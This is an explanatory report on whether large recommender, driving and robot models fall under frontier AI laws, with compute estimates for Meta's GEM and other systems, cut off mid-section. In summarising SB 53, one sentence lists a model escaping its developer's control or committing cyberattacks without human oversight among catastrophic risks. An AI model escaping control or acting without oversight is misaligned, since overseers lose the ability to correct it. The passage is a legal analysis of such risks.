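# Large recommender, driving and robot models outside frontier AI law

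## The three kinds of system and the rules that pass them by

Frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most capable general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union included the first of these laws in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. California followed with SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois followed with SB 315. The laws differ in detail, but all of them require the largest developers to assess how a model could cause large-scale harm and to report serious incidents to a public authority. They also use roughly the same two criteria to determine which models they cover, namely the amount of computation used in training and whether the model is general, meaning that people can put it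 to many different uses.

Large models also include recommenders, which choose the posts, videos, products and advertisements that people see online; driving policies, which steer cars; and robot models, which move mechanical arms and, increasingly, whole bodies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its main advertising model on thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI training), a scale it describes as typical only of modern language models. Frontier AI law mostly does not cover these systems, whatever their size. Older kinds of law govern them instead, with platform law covering recommenders, vehicle law covering cars and product-safety law covering robots.

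### Training compute as a legal trigger

To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second.

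An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). At that rate, ten A100s would take a year to reach 10^23 FLOP, the lowest figure relevant here, and ten thousand would take a year to reach 10^26, the highest. Real training runs need more chips because no cluster sustains its rated speed, though newer processors are several times faster. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming an hourly price they call optimistic and excluding staff and failed experiments.

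Three figures do most of the legal work.

| Training compute | Where | What follows for the developer | A100 chips running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU (Commission guidelines) | If the model can also generate language, images or video, it normally counts as a general-purpose AI model: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | about 10 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU (AI Act, Article 51) | A general-purpose AI model presumably carries systemic risk in the AI Act's sense: model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | about 1,000 |
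| 10^26 operations | California, New York, Illinois | A foundation model becomes a "frontier model": transparency reports and incident reports, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | about 10,000 |

These figures differ in legal force. The 10^25 presumption is in the Act itself (*Article 51*, European Commission consolidated text). The Commission may adjust the number as technology changes, and a developer whose model exceeds it can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The 10^23 figure comes only from guidelines, and the Commission describes it as an indicative test that can err in both directions, since a larger model may be too narrow to count and a smaller one may be general enough to qualify. The three state laws share a template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026),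 and those of New York and Illinois both take effect on 1 January 2027.

The United States has no matching federal threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order tied reporting duties to a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations today and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

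Legislators set thresholds by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, mostly because developers can estimate it in advance. A regulator that wants to act before a model reaches the public needs a test that works before the model exists. Capability evaluations need a finished model and user numbers need a released one, but a developer has to book its chips in advance and so knows roughly how much compute it will use. *Recital 112* of the AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, makes this point (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way. California's SB 53, kept by the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly requires officials who propose new definitions to weigh whether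 a developer could tell before training that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether an outsider could check it. Compute does well on all three. For example, a cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

Compute has also tracked capability, at least for general models. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. As loss falls, performance on practical tasks tends to rise, and a more capable model can do more damage when it is misused or when it fails in wide use. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's site, more cautiously describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

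Compute is only loosely related to capability and risk, as Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, acknowledge. Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale for a while before it improves. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute every year. Risk also depends on a model's surroundings, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope. They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter, an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look, and that the closer look should decide which safeguards a developer needs.

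Compute thresholds have a further weakness for these systems, because a FLOP count means something different when all the compute goes into one narrow job. The scaling evidence that legislators relied on comes from general models, where extra compute improves many abilities at once. More compute improves a recommender too, and Meta reports that the gains from its advertising model grow predictably with data and compute. But those gains are in advertising, and there is no reason to expect a better click predictor to know more chemistry.

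There is also some disagreement over which compute to count. The AI Act counts the compute used for everything that enhances a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and making synthetic data. The state laws also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run because, they argue, later stages usually add about one per cent. Their figures date from 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. Even then, a small robotics model was their one clear exception, with fine-tuning that took about twice the compute of its main run.

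### How each kind of system works

A **recommender model** ranks items for a particular person. When someone opens an app, the platform cannot examine every item it holds, so a quick, crude method first narrows millions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A larger model then uses what the platform knows about the user to predict how they would respond to each candidate, such as how likely they are to click on it or how many seconds they would watch. The platform combines these predictions into one score for each candidate and shows the highest-scoring items.

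In advertising, the score can be as simple as the price per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose one advertiser pays $2.00 per click and the model gives its ad a 1 per cent chance of being clicked, while another pays $0.50 and its ad has a 6 per cent chance. The first ad is worth two cents each time it appears and the second is worth three, so the second ranks higher. Small errors in the predicted probabilities add up to a lot of money over billions of views, which is why platforms keep paying for larger models.

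Meta's advertising model, GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), predicts clicks and conversions, a conversion being a purchase or some other action that the advertiser wants. Its inputs are sequences, such as a user's history of clicks and views, which can be thousands of events long, and fixed attributes, such as age, location and ad format. By Meta's own measurement, GEM raised ad conversions on Instagram by 5 per cent in a single quarter. GEM is too large to run each time a page loads, so Meta uses its outputs to train hundreds of smaller models, which rank the ads on Facebook and Instagram. Users therefore encounter only the small models, not the one that took a large amount of compute to train. Meta also keeps training GEM on fresh data after launch, which makes it harder to decide when to stop counting its training compute.

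Meta calls GEM a "foundation model", the same term the state laws use for the models they cover. The laws define the term by how general a model is, so Meta's use of it doesn't determine whether GEM is covered.

A **driving policy** turns sensor data into either a line of points for a car to follow over the next few seconds or direct commands to its steering and brakes. It updates this output many times a second. Cameras supply colour and detail. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar does something similar with radio waves, which work better in fog and also reveal speed. Some carmakers use cameras alone. In older designs, one program finds the other cars and pedestrians, a second predicts where they will go, and a third plans a route between them. Many newer designs use a single network for most of this, which engineers train largely on recordings of human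 driving.

How much the human still has to do is a separate matter. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and regulators in many countries borrow its scale. The levels that matter most at present are these:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver watches the road the whole time and remains in charge.
- Level 3: the system does the whole driving task in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.
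- Level 4: within its stated conditions the system needs nobody. If something goes wrong it brings the car to a safe stop by itself. Waymo's driverless taxis work at this level.

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, so the term applies from level 3 up. The levels describe how driving is divided between person and machine, so they are a poor guide to the size or skill of the model. If a carmaker puts a very large driving policy into a level 2 car, regulators will still treat the system as driver assistance.

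Most current **robot models** are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words ("put the red cup in the sink") and produces motor commands. For a robot arm, these are typically a handful of numbers that specify how far to move the hand in each direction, how much to rotate it, and whether to close the gripper. After each small movement, the cameras take new pictures and the model computes the next one. Engineers train VLAs on demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot by remote control. Demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers start with a model already trained on text and images from the web and then teach it to move. The resulting robot controller retains much of a language model, which makes it an awkward fit for frontier AI law.

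### Sectoral and horizontal rules

Sectoral regulation means rules for one industry or product, which that industry's regulator enforces. In the EU, for example, a manufacturer cannot sell a new model of car until a national authority has approved it under vehicle safety rules, regardless of who wrote the software. Horizontal regulation means rules for a technology in every industry that uses it. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is horizontal, so a developer owes the same documentation whether its customers are banks or game studios.

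The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, adds its duties to those under any other law, so a carmaker that trained a frontier model would have to meet both sets. The definition of a covered model excludes most cars, robots and recommenders, and no rule transfers them to another regulator.

One argument for this arrangement is that many harms come from how people use a model rather than from the model itself. Heim and Koessler think that rules against such harms should apply to the use. Their examples are bias in hiring, education and public services, where knowing the number of training operations would help a regulator very little. By the same reasoning, a vehicle regulator should ask whether a car drives safely, and should not much care whether training took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP. I find this hard to fault, but it depends on the sector having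 rules that cover the model and a regulator with the skill to apply them, and a sector may lack either.

The laws may leave these systems out deliberately, because legislators judged narrow models to be less dangerous, or only because they wrote the definitions with chatbots in mind. There is some evidence of a deliberate judgement in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines exclude specialised models even above 10^23 FLOP. But the examples in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) are transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming, and none of those is as large a business as advertising or as physically dangerous as a car.

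The other question is whether the risks justify the exclusion. The state laws address "catastrophic risk", which in SB 53 means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A faulty update to a large fleet of cars could plausibly hurt more than 50 people in an afternoon, but it would be hard to fit into any of those categories. A recommender that slightly harmed millions of users over several years would also fail the single-incident test.

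## How much compute these systems use

Developers of recommenders, driving policies and robot models rarely publish a model's total training compute, so most of the figures below are estimates. There are two ways to make one. If a developer reports how many operations each training example takes and how many examples the model saw, the total is the product of the two. If it reports only its hardware, the sum is:

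training compute = number of GPUs × peak speed of each × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The first method is better because it needs no guesses about chips. Meta researchers have published enough information for outsiders to use it on three recommenders.

### Three recommenders from Meta's researchers

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Wukong*, described a recommender design that keeps improving as it grows, which earlier designs had mostly failed to do. Their data consisted of 146 billion records of a user encountering an item, with 720 features describing each one, and the model had to predict whether the user would show interest. The largest version took 108 billion operations per example:

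1.08 × 10^11 FLOP × 1.46 × 10^11 examples ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

(The rounder figure of 100 GFLOP in the paper's abstract gives 1.5 × 10^22.) That is about a sixth of 10^23, the lowest threshold in frontier AI law, and the team used no more than 256 H100 GPUs. It was still a large increase for the field, since one earlier scaling study that Zhang and colleagues cite used less than 10^19 FLOP for its biggest model.

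A newer Meta model, ULTRA-HSTU, ranks videos using up to 16,384 of a user's past actions. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that training it takes 0.639 trillion operations per example, six times as many as Wukong. But the researchers trained it on 85 per cent of about 6 billion samples, so the total was only about 3.3 × 10^21 operations. The samples were a subset of Meta's logs, and the version that now serves billions of people may have been trained on more.

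The third is Kunlun, which Meta uses in its advertising models. In *Kunlun*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe training versions of it in one pass over more than 70 billion samples, with up to 180 billion operations per sample. That operation count covers only the forward pass, which produces a prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, usually takes about twice as much compute. Tripling the forward-pass total to include both gives roughly 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP for the largest run.

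Some published work outside Meta uses far less compute. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (Brüel Gabrielsson, 2026) reports about 600 experiments on shopping data, the largest of which used 10^19 floating-point operations.

All of these runs are below 10^23. They are also research experiments, which companies keep small so they can run many. The model Meta trains for its advertising business takes far more compute.

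### An estimate for GEM

In August 2026 Meta said it trains GEM, the large advertising model that teaches its smaller ones, on "several thousand" of the latest GPUs. Those GPUs reach 20 to 25 per cent of their peak speed, double the earlier rate, and total training FLOP grew fourfold in 12 months. Higher utilisation accounts for a twofold increase, so the remaining twofold increase has to come from more GPUs or longer training. This is consistent with PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains*, which reports that Meta doubled GEM's GPU cluster in the last quarter of 2025.

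Meta gave neither the exact number of GPUs nor the length of a run, so an estimate has to assume some of its inputs:

- 4,000 GPUs. This is an assumption, at the modest end of "several thousand".
- A peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second each. This is also an assumption, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's B200 generation in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Meta names no chip, but PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention* reports tests on B200s in Meta's clusters for code that GEM uses.
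- 22.5 per cent utilisation, the middle of Meta's range.

Multiplying these gives 2.25 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^23 per day. The only remaining unknown is the length of the run, which determines which thresholds GEM passes.

| Assumptions | FLOP per day | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GPUs | 1.9 × 10^23 | 51 days | 17 months |
| 8,000 GPUs | 3.9 × 10^23 | 26 days | 8 to 9 months |
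| 4,000 GPUs at half the peak speed | 1.0 × 10^23 | 103 days | 34 months |

The last row is included because the rated speed may be too high. Meta reports that one piece of GEM's code ran at 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP per second while keeping the chip's main arithmetic units 97 per cent busy. PyTorch reports that Meta limits the power its B200s may draw, which slows them. If Meta measured utilisation against the lower speed the chips reach in practice, the daily total would be about half. The total could also be too low, because the newest GPUs run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic and Meta does some of GEM's training in 8 bits.

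GEM reaches 10^23 within about a day on any of these assumptions, so it has almost certainly passed the lowest threshold. I am much less sure that it has reached 10^25. Kunlun allows a rough check because, according to PyTorch, Meta has built it into GEM. If GEM used as much compute per sample as Kunlun's largest version, 4,000 GPUs would process about 360 billion samples a day, five times Kunlun's whole training set. A run of 10^25 would then take about 18 trillion samples, which is a lot of data even for Meta. Either GEM uses considerably more compute per sample than Kunlun, or it trains on far more data, or its runs stop short of 10^25.

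If a GEM run did total 10^25 today and Meta kept up its fourfold yearly growth, it would pass 10^26 in about 20 months.

### Why recommenders keep growing

Meta has a commercial reason to keep going, and Hou and colleagues express it as an equation:

NE(C) = NE₀ − η × log(C / C₀)

C is the compute used and C₀ is a smaller baseline amount. NE, or normalised entropy, measures prediction error. A model that predicts the average click rate for every ad scores 1, and a perfect model scores 0. NE₀ is the error at the baseline, and η (eta) sets how quickly the error falls. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by the same amount. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP therefore helps as much as going from 10^23 to 10^24, but takes ten times as much additional compute.

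Small improvements in these models can be worth large sums. Zhang and colleagues found that quadrupling Wukong's compute per example improved its loss by about 0.1 per cent, and they treat 0.02 per cent as significant. Hou and colleagues report that Kunlun raised Meta's main business metrics by 1.2 per cent. PPC Land puts Meta's advertising revenue for 2025 at $196.2 billion, so one per cent more would be nearly $2 billion a year. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a 10^26-operation run would cost about $70 million. Even if the real cost were several times higher, a model that raised revenue by half a per cent would easily pay for itself.

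The equation can't hold at every level of compute, because error can't fall below zero and some clicks are unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues tested their version over only a hundredfold range of compute per example. But the sequence model inside GEM follows the same kind of curve, and Meta says the model's scaling law "shows no signs of saturation".

### Why utilisation changes the count

Hou and colleagues report that earlier recommenders reached only 3 to 15 per cent of a GPU's peak speed, against 40 to 60 per cent for language models. Most of the gap comes from the data. One user's history may have a few hundred events and another's tens of thousands, and padding them to the same length would waste up to half the compute. Many of the calculations are also small and oddly shaped, so the GPU spends time waiting for memory. In a large cluster, every GPU also waits for the slowest one. According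 to Meta, the most heavily loaded GPU in GEM's cluster had about 15 per cent more work than the average at each step, until engineers found a better way to distribute the long histories.

Kunlun raised utilisation from 17 to 37 per cent, measured on a single GPU. GEM's 20 to 25 per cent isn't comparable because it includes the losses from coordinating thousands of GPUs.

A regulator therefore cannot work out training compute from the number of chips alone. At full rated speed, the 4,000 GPUs in the estimate above would perform 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, more than four times GEM's estimated total. The same GPUs training a language model at 50 per cent utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in 23 days instead of 51. Without the utilisation rate, a cloud company's rental records give only an upper limit. Engineers can also raise a model's training compute without buying more chips, as Meta did when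 it doubled GEM's utilisation.

Heim and Koessler's point that better algorithms need less compute also holds for recommenders. The largest ULTRA-HSTU model used 60 per cent less compute per training example than an older design given user histories of the same length, and it predicted better.

### Driving

Carmakers tend to publish the size of their clusters, which is a poor guide to the size of their models. Tesla said it had finished a cluster of about 50,000 H100 GPUs in Texas at the end of 2024. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, the low end for language models, the whole cluster could perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day and pass 10^25 in six days. But companies normally divide a cluster that size among many experiments, and the announcement does not show that Tesla ever used all of it for one run.

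XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, comes a little closer to describing a training run. In April 2025 it announced a cluster with a capacity of 10^19 FLOP per second and said a full development cycle could take as little as five days. At its rated speed, the whole cluster would perform 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in five days, a bit under half of 10^25. The real figure for one model is probably well below that.

Wayve, a British company, gave enough detail about GAIA-1 in 2023 for a better estimate. GAIA-1 is a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, in this case by generating video of a road. Wayve trained the model's main component for 15 days on 64 A100s, which comes to at most 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

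In 2025, Waymo researchers trained models of different sizes on about 500,000 hours of driving and found that the models' predictions of how traffic would move improved smoothly with compute, as language models do. That gives driving companies a reason to build bigger models, but a car has to run its model on board in a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the version used on the road.

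### Robots and world models

Robot models have used less compute. Training OpenVLA, an open model that academic researchers released in 2024, took 21,500 A100-hours, which is at most 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP at the chip's full speed. Nvidia reported using about 50,000 H100-hours for GR00T N1, its 2025 model for humanoid robots. At 40 to 60 per cent utilisation, that is 7 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so GR00T N1 may be above or below the lowest threshold.

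Some of the best-known robot companies have disclosed less about their compute. Physical Intelligence described the data and design of its first general model, π0, in 2024 but gave no compute total. Generalist, another robotics start-up, announced in 2025 that it had trained on 270,000 hours of data from people and robots handling objects, but it gave no compute total either. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics on Gemini 2.0, a general model whose training compute Google has not published.

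The largest compute figure in this area is for Nvidia's Cosmos, a family of world models that generate video for training robots and cars. Nvidia said in January 2025 that it had used 10,000 H100s over three months. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This total covers every model in the family, and Nvidia did not say how much went to the largest one.

These driving and robot figures are one to three years old, and newer models have probably used more compute. They would need a lot more to reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, since GR00T N1 used roughly a thousandth of that.

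### What to include in the count

Even with perfect records, people could reasonably disagree about a model's total.

**Continuous retraining.** Meta keeps training GEM after launch, so the model's total compute depends on when the count starts and stops. If the count runs from the first day, at the estimated 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, GEM passes 10^25 after 51 days and 10^26 after 17 months. Counted this way, any model trained for long enough will pass every threshold. If the count restarts with each new version, and Meta releases one a month, each version totals about 6 × 10^24 and none passes 10^25. Separate versions may soon disappear, because Meta wants to update the weights of its largest ad-ranking model in place and almost instantly.

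Recommenders store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every user, product and place they cover. These lists are kept in huge tables. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, so the tables add many parameters but very little compute. Between Zhang and colleagues' smallest and largest Wukong models, compute per example rose about 200-fold, while the number of parameters rose only from 628 billion to 644 billion.

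People often estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens and then by six. Applied to Wukong, with examples in place of tokens, this rule gives 5.6 × 10^23 operations, about 36 times the real figure and well over the lowest threshold. Brüel Gabrielsson uses the same rule but leaves out the parameters in embedding tables.

Meta trains small models on the outputs of a large one, GEM, a method called distillation. If GEM's compute counts towards each small model's total, Meta has hundreds of very large models; otherwise, the small models all look tiny. Part of GEM works slightly differently. According to Meta's account of its sequence model, a large model summarises each user's history in advance, and a smaller one uses the summary when it ranks ads. One product then depends on two models, each of which could stay below a compute threshold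 that their total exceeds.

Driving and robotics companies train their systems partly in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Much of the compute goes into physics and graphics, and it is unclear whether rendering a simulated road counts as training a driving policy. World models complicate the accounting further. If a robot learns from video that the world model Cosmos generated, the compute for generating that video is arguably part of the robot's training, and one could argue for including a share of the compute that trained Cosmos.

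Many robot models start from a language model. OpenVLA began with Llama 2, whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters and which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training that version took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, at least three times what the robot training added. The combined total is as much as 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenVLA is therefore well under the lowest threshold if its builders have to count only their own training, and possibly just over it if they also have to count Meta's.

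The table below uses the narrower count throughout, leaving out inherited compute unless it says otherwise.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brüel Gabrielsson's largest run (2026) | 10^19 | Reported | None |
| ULTRA-HSTU, largest (2026) | 3.3 × 10^21 | Estimated from reported compute per example and data | None |
| Wukong, largest (2024) | 1.6 × 10^22 | Estimated from reported compute per example and data | None |
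| Kunlun, largest (2026) | About 3.8 × 10^22 | Same, assuming the backward pass costs twice the forward | None |
| GEM (2026) | About 1.9 × 10^23 per day | Estimated; GPU number and speed assumed, run length unknown | 10^23 almost certainly; 10^25 if a run lasts about two months |
| GAIA-1, main component (2023) | At most 2.6 × 10^22 | Estimated from reported GPU time | None |
| XPeng, one development cycle (2025) | At most 4.3 × 10^24 | Estimated from cluster capacity | Unknown for any one model |
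| Tesla's Texas cluster (2024) | About 1.7 × 10^24 per day | Capacity of the cluster, with utilisation assumed | Unknown for any one model |
| OpenVLA (2024) | At most 2.4 × 10^22; up to 1.1 × 10^23 with Llama 2 | Estimated from reported GPU time | None, or possibly 10^23 with Llama 2 |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | 0.7 to 1.1 × 10^23 | Estimated from reported GPU time | Borderline at 10^23 |
| Cosmos, whole family (2025) | About 3 × 10^25 | Estimated from reported GPUs and duration | 10^25 for the family; unknown for any one model |

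## How the laws use generality to decide what is covered

Suppose an advertising company trains a model to estimate how likely a person is to click on an advertisement and then buy something. The model outputs only those probabilities, so it cannot generate text or images, and it runs only on the company's own servers. The company trains one version with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about what GEM's cluster would perform in 100 days on the estimate above, and later a larger version with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

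The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models and the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to general models. They would not cover either ranker, even though the smaller one exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold and the larger one exceeds every compute threshold in frontier AI law.

### The EU definition

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce the definition in full. It starts with any AI model, "including" one trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, the answers a model learns from are already in the training data, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of an existing sentence. The word "including" means that training a model this way is an example, not a requirement.

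The model must then display "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The rankers do not meet this test, because they make two closely related predictions about one kind of event. Counting tasks more finely could bring them in, for example by treating choosing holiday adverts for pensioners and choosing running-shoe adverts for students as different tasks. But almost any model would then perform a wide range of tasks, including a chess program that faces many different openings.

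It must also be possible to build the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". A ranker might well meet this requirement, given that Meta uses GEM's outputs to train hundreds of smaller models across two apps. That alone wouldn't bring it under the definition, because a model has to satisfy every part. The definition also excludes models used for research and prototyping before they reach the market, so a purely experimental run like Wukong's would fall outside it even if the model were general.

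Recitals 97 to 99 explain the definition. Recital 97 separates a model from the AI system built around it. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example because they can produce many kinds of content for many kinds of task. Recital 98 makes it less clear that recommenders fall outside the definition. It treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. The recommender Wukong meets the size condition, with more than 600 billion parameters, nearly all of them in embedding tables. Whether a recommender meets the training condition depends on how it learns. Predicting clicks from labelled records is ordinary supervised learning, but predicting the next event in a user's history is much closer to what a language model does. Recitals guide courts in reading the articles and cannot extend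 them, so a recommender that does only one thing should stay outside the definition whatever its parameter count.

### The Commission's test

The Commission concluded that it could not feasibly list the abilities that make a model general, so it chose the simpler 10^23 test. To meet that test, a model must also generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

The compute figure comes from eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of its original examples, trained by academics and non-profits for research, were unrepresentative. It added the language requirement because models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in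 its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The smaller ranker was trained with 200 times the required compute but fails the test because it does not generate language.

The European Commission illustrates the limits with hypothetical models, each of which took 10^24 FLOP to train:

- A model that only plays chess or video games, or only simulates weather or other physical systems, fails the test because it generates no language and no images or video from text.
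- A model that only transcribes speech, reads text aloud, sharpens images, fills in damaged parts of images or composes music from written prompts passes the test on paper. The Commission still excludes it because its tasks are narrow.
- A sound-effects model that can also produce speech is outside too, if its speech is too poor to stay consistent through a short conversation.

Among the Commission's examples, the rankers most resemble the chess and weather models. But none of the examples is a recommender, a driving policy or a robot model, and none used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also excludes each example only if the model is competent at nothing beyond its narrow task. Because the test can wrongly include or wrongly exclude a model, the company could not rely on the absence of text alone if its ranker turned out to have other abilities.

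The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

### Why the 10^25 presumption does not reach the ranker

Article 51 of the AI Act divides general-purpose models into those with and without systemic risk. It classes a model as having systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models, it covers neither the smaller ranker nor the larger one, and it wouldn't cover a ranker trained with 10^28 FLOP.

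The company therefore has nothing to rebut. It can decide for itself that its ranker is not general-purpose, and the rules on general-purpose models do not require it to tell the Commission, so a regulator may never learn that a model of this size exists.

A provider whose model is general-purpose has to do much more to escape the higher class. It must report its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it reached the number. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent. The provider can then use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The European Commission also strongly advises sending details such as the architecture, the number of training examples and the expected use of tools. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must call the presumption "manifestly" into question.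 It cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the rules.

The provider must meet the heavier duties while it waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and allow a response.

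The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk when its compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the number of users. A ranker that serves billions of people would score highly on these. But Article 51 lets the Commission designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a ranker, however many people the ranker affects.

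A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. If a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, its duties still apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission may fine it.

### Internal use

In the EU, the rules on placing a model on the market often cover a model that never leaves a company's servers. The European Commission treats a general-purpose model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Under Recital 97, a company also places its own model on the market when it builds the model into a system that it sells or puts into service.

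The rankers would easily meet these conditions, since the company sells advertising based on their predictions. Even GEM, which no user encounters directly, is arguably essential to Meta's advertising service. Only their lack of generality therefore keeps such models from being covered. A general-purpose model inside a very large platform also benefits from a separate presumption under EU platform law.

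### Counting and modifying

If a ranker did count as general-purpose, the guidelines would settle several of the accounting questions that GEM raises:

- The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, including everything its provider does to it after release. A new version every month would not restart the count, so on the earlier estimate GEM would pass 10^25 after 51 days.
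- When a large model trains a smaller one through distillation, the smaller model's total excludes the larger one's compute. Meta's hundreds of small ad models would stay small.
- Every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so GEM gets no discount for the training Meta does in 8 bits.
- Compute that generates synthetic training data counts towards the 10^25 threshold unless the data is public, even if the developer throws most of the data away. This would matter to a carmaker that trains on video from a private world model.

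A company that modifies a general-purpose model trained by somebody else becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a retailer takes an open language model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and trains it further to rank products. If the retailer uses 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the original compute, it remains an ordinary customer. If it uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the original, it becomes a provider, assuming the result is still general-purpose. That assumption is doubtful for a ranker and hard to settle for robot models that contain a language model.

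If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. A modifier who crosses the limit has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original carried systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these limits at present.

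### The foundation-model definition in the states

California, New York and Illinois all define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks (AGORA's copy of SB 53; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The smaller ranker is below the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, so the definition matters only for the larger one.

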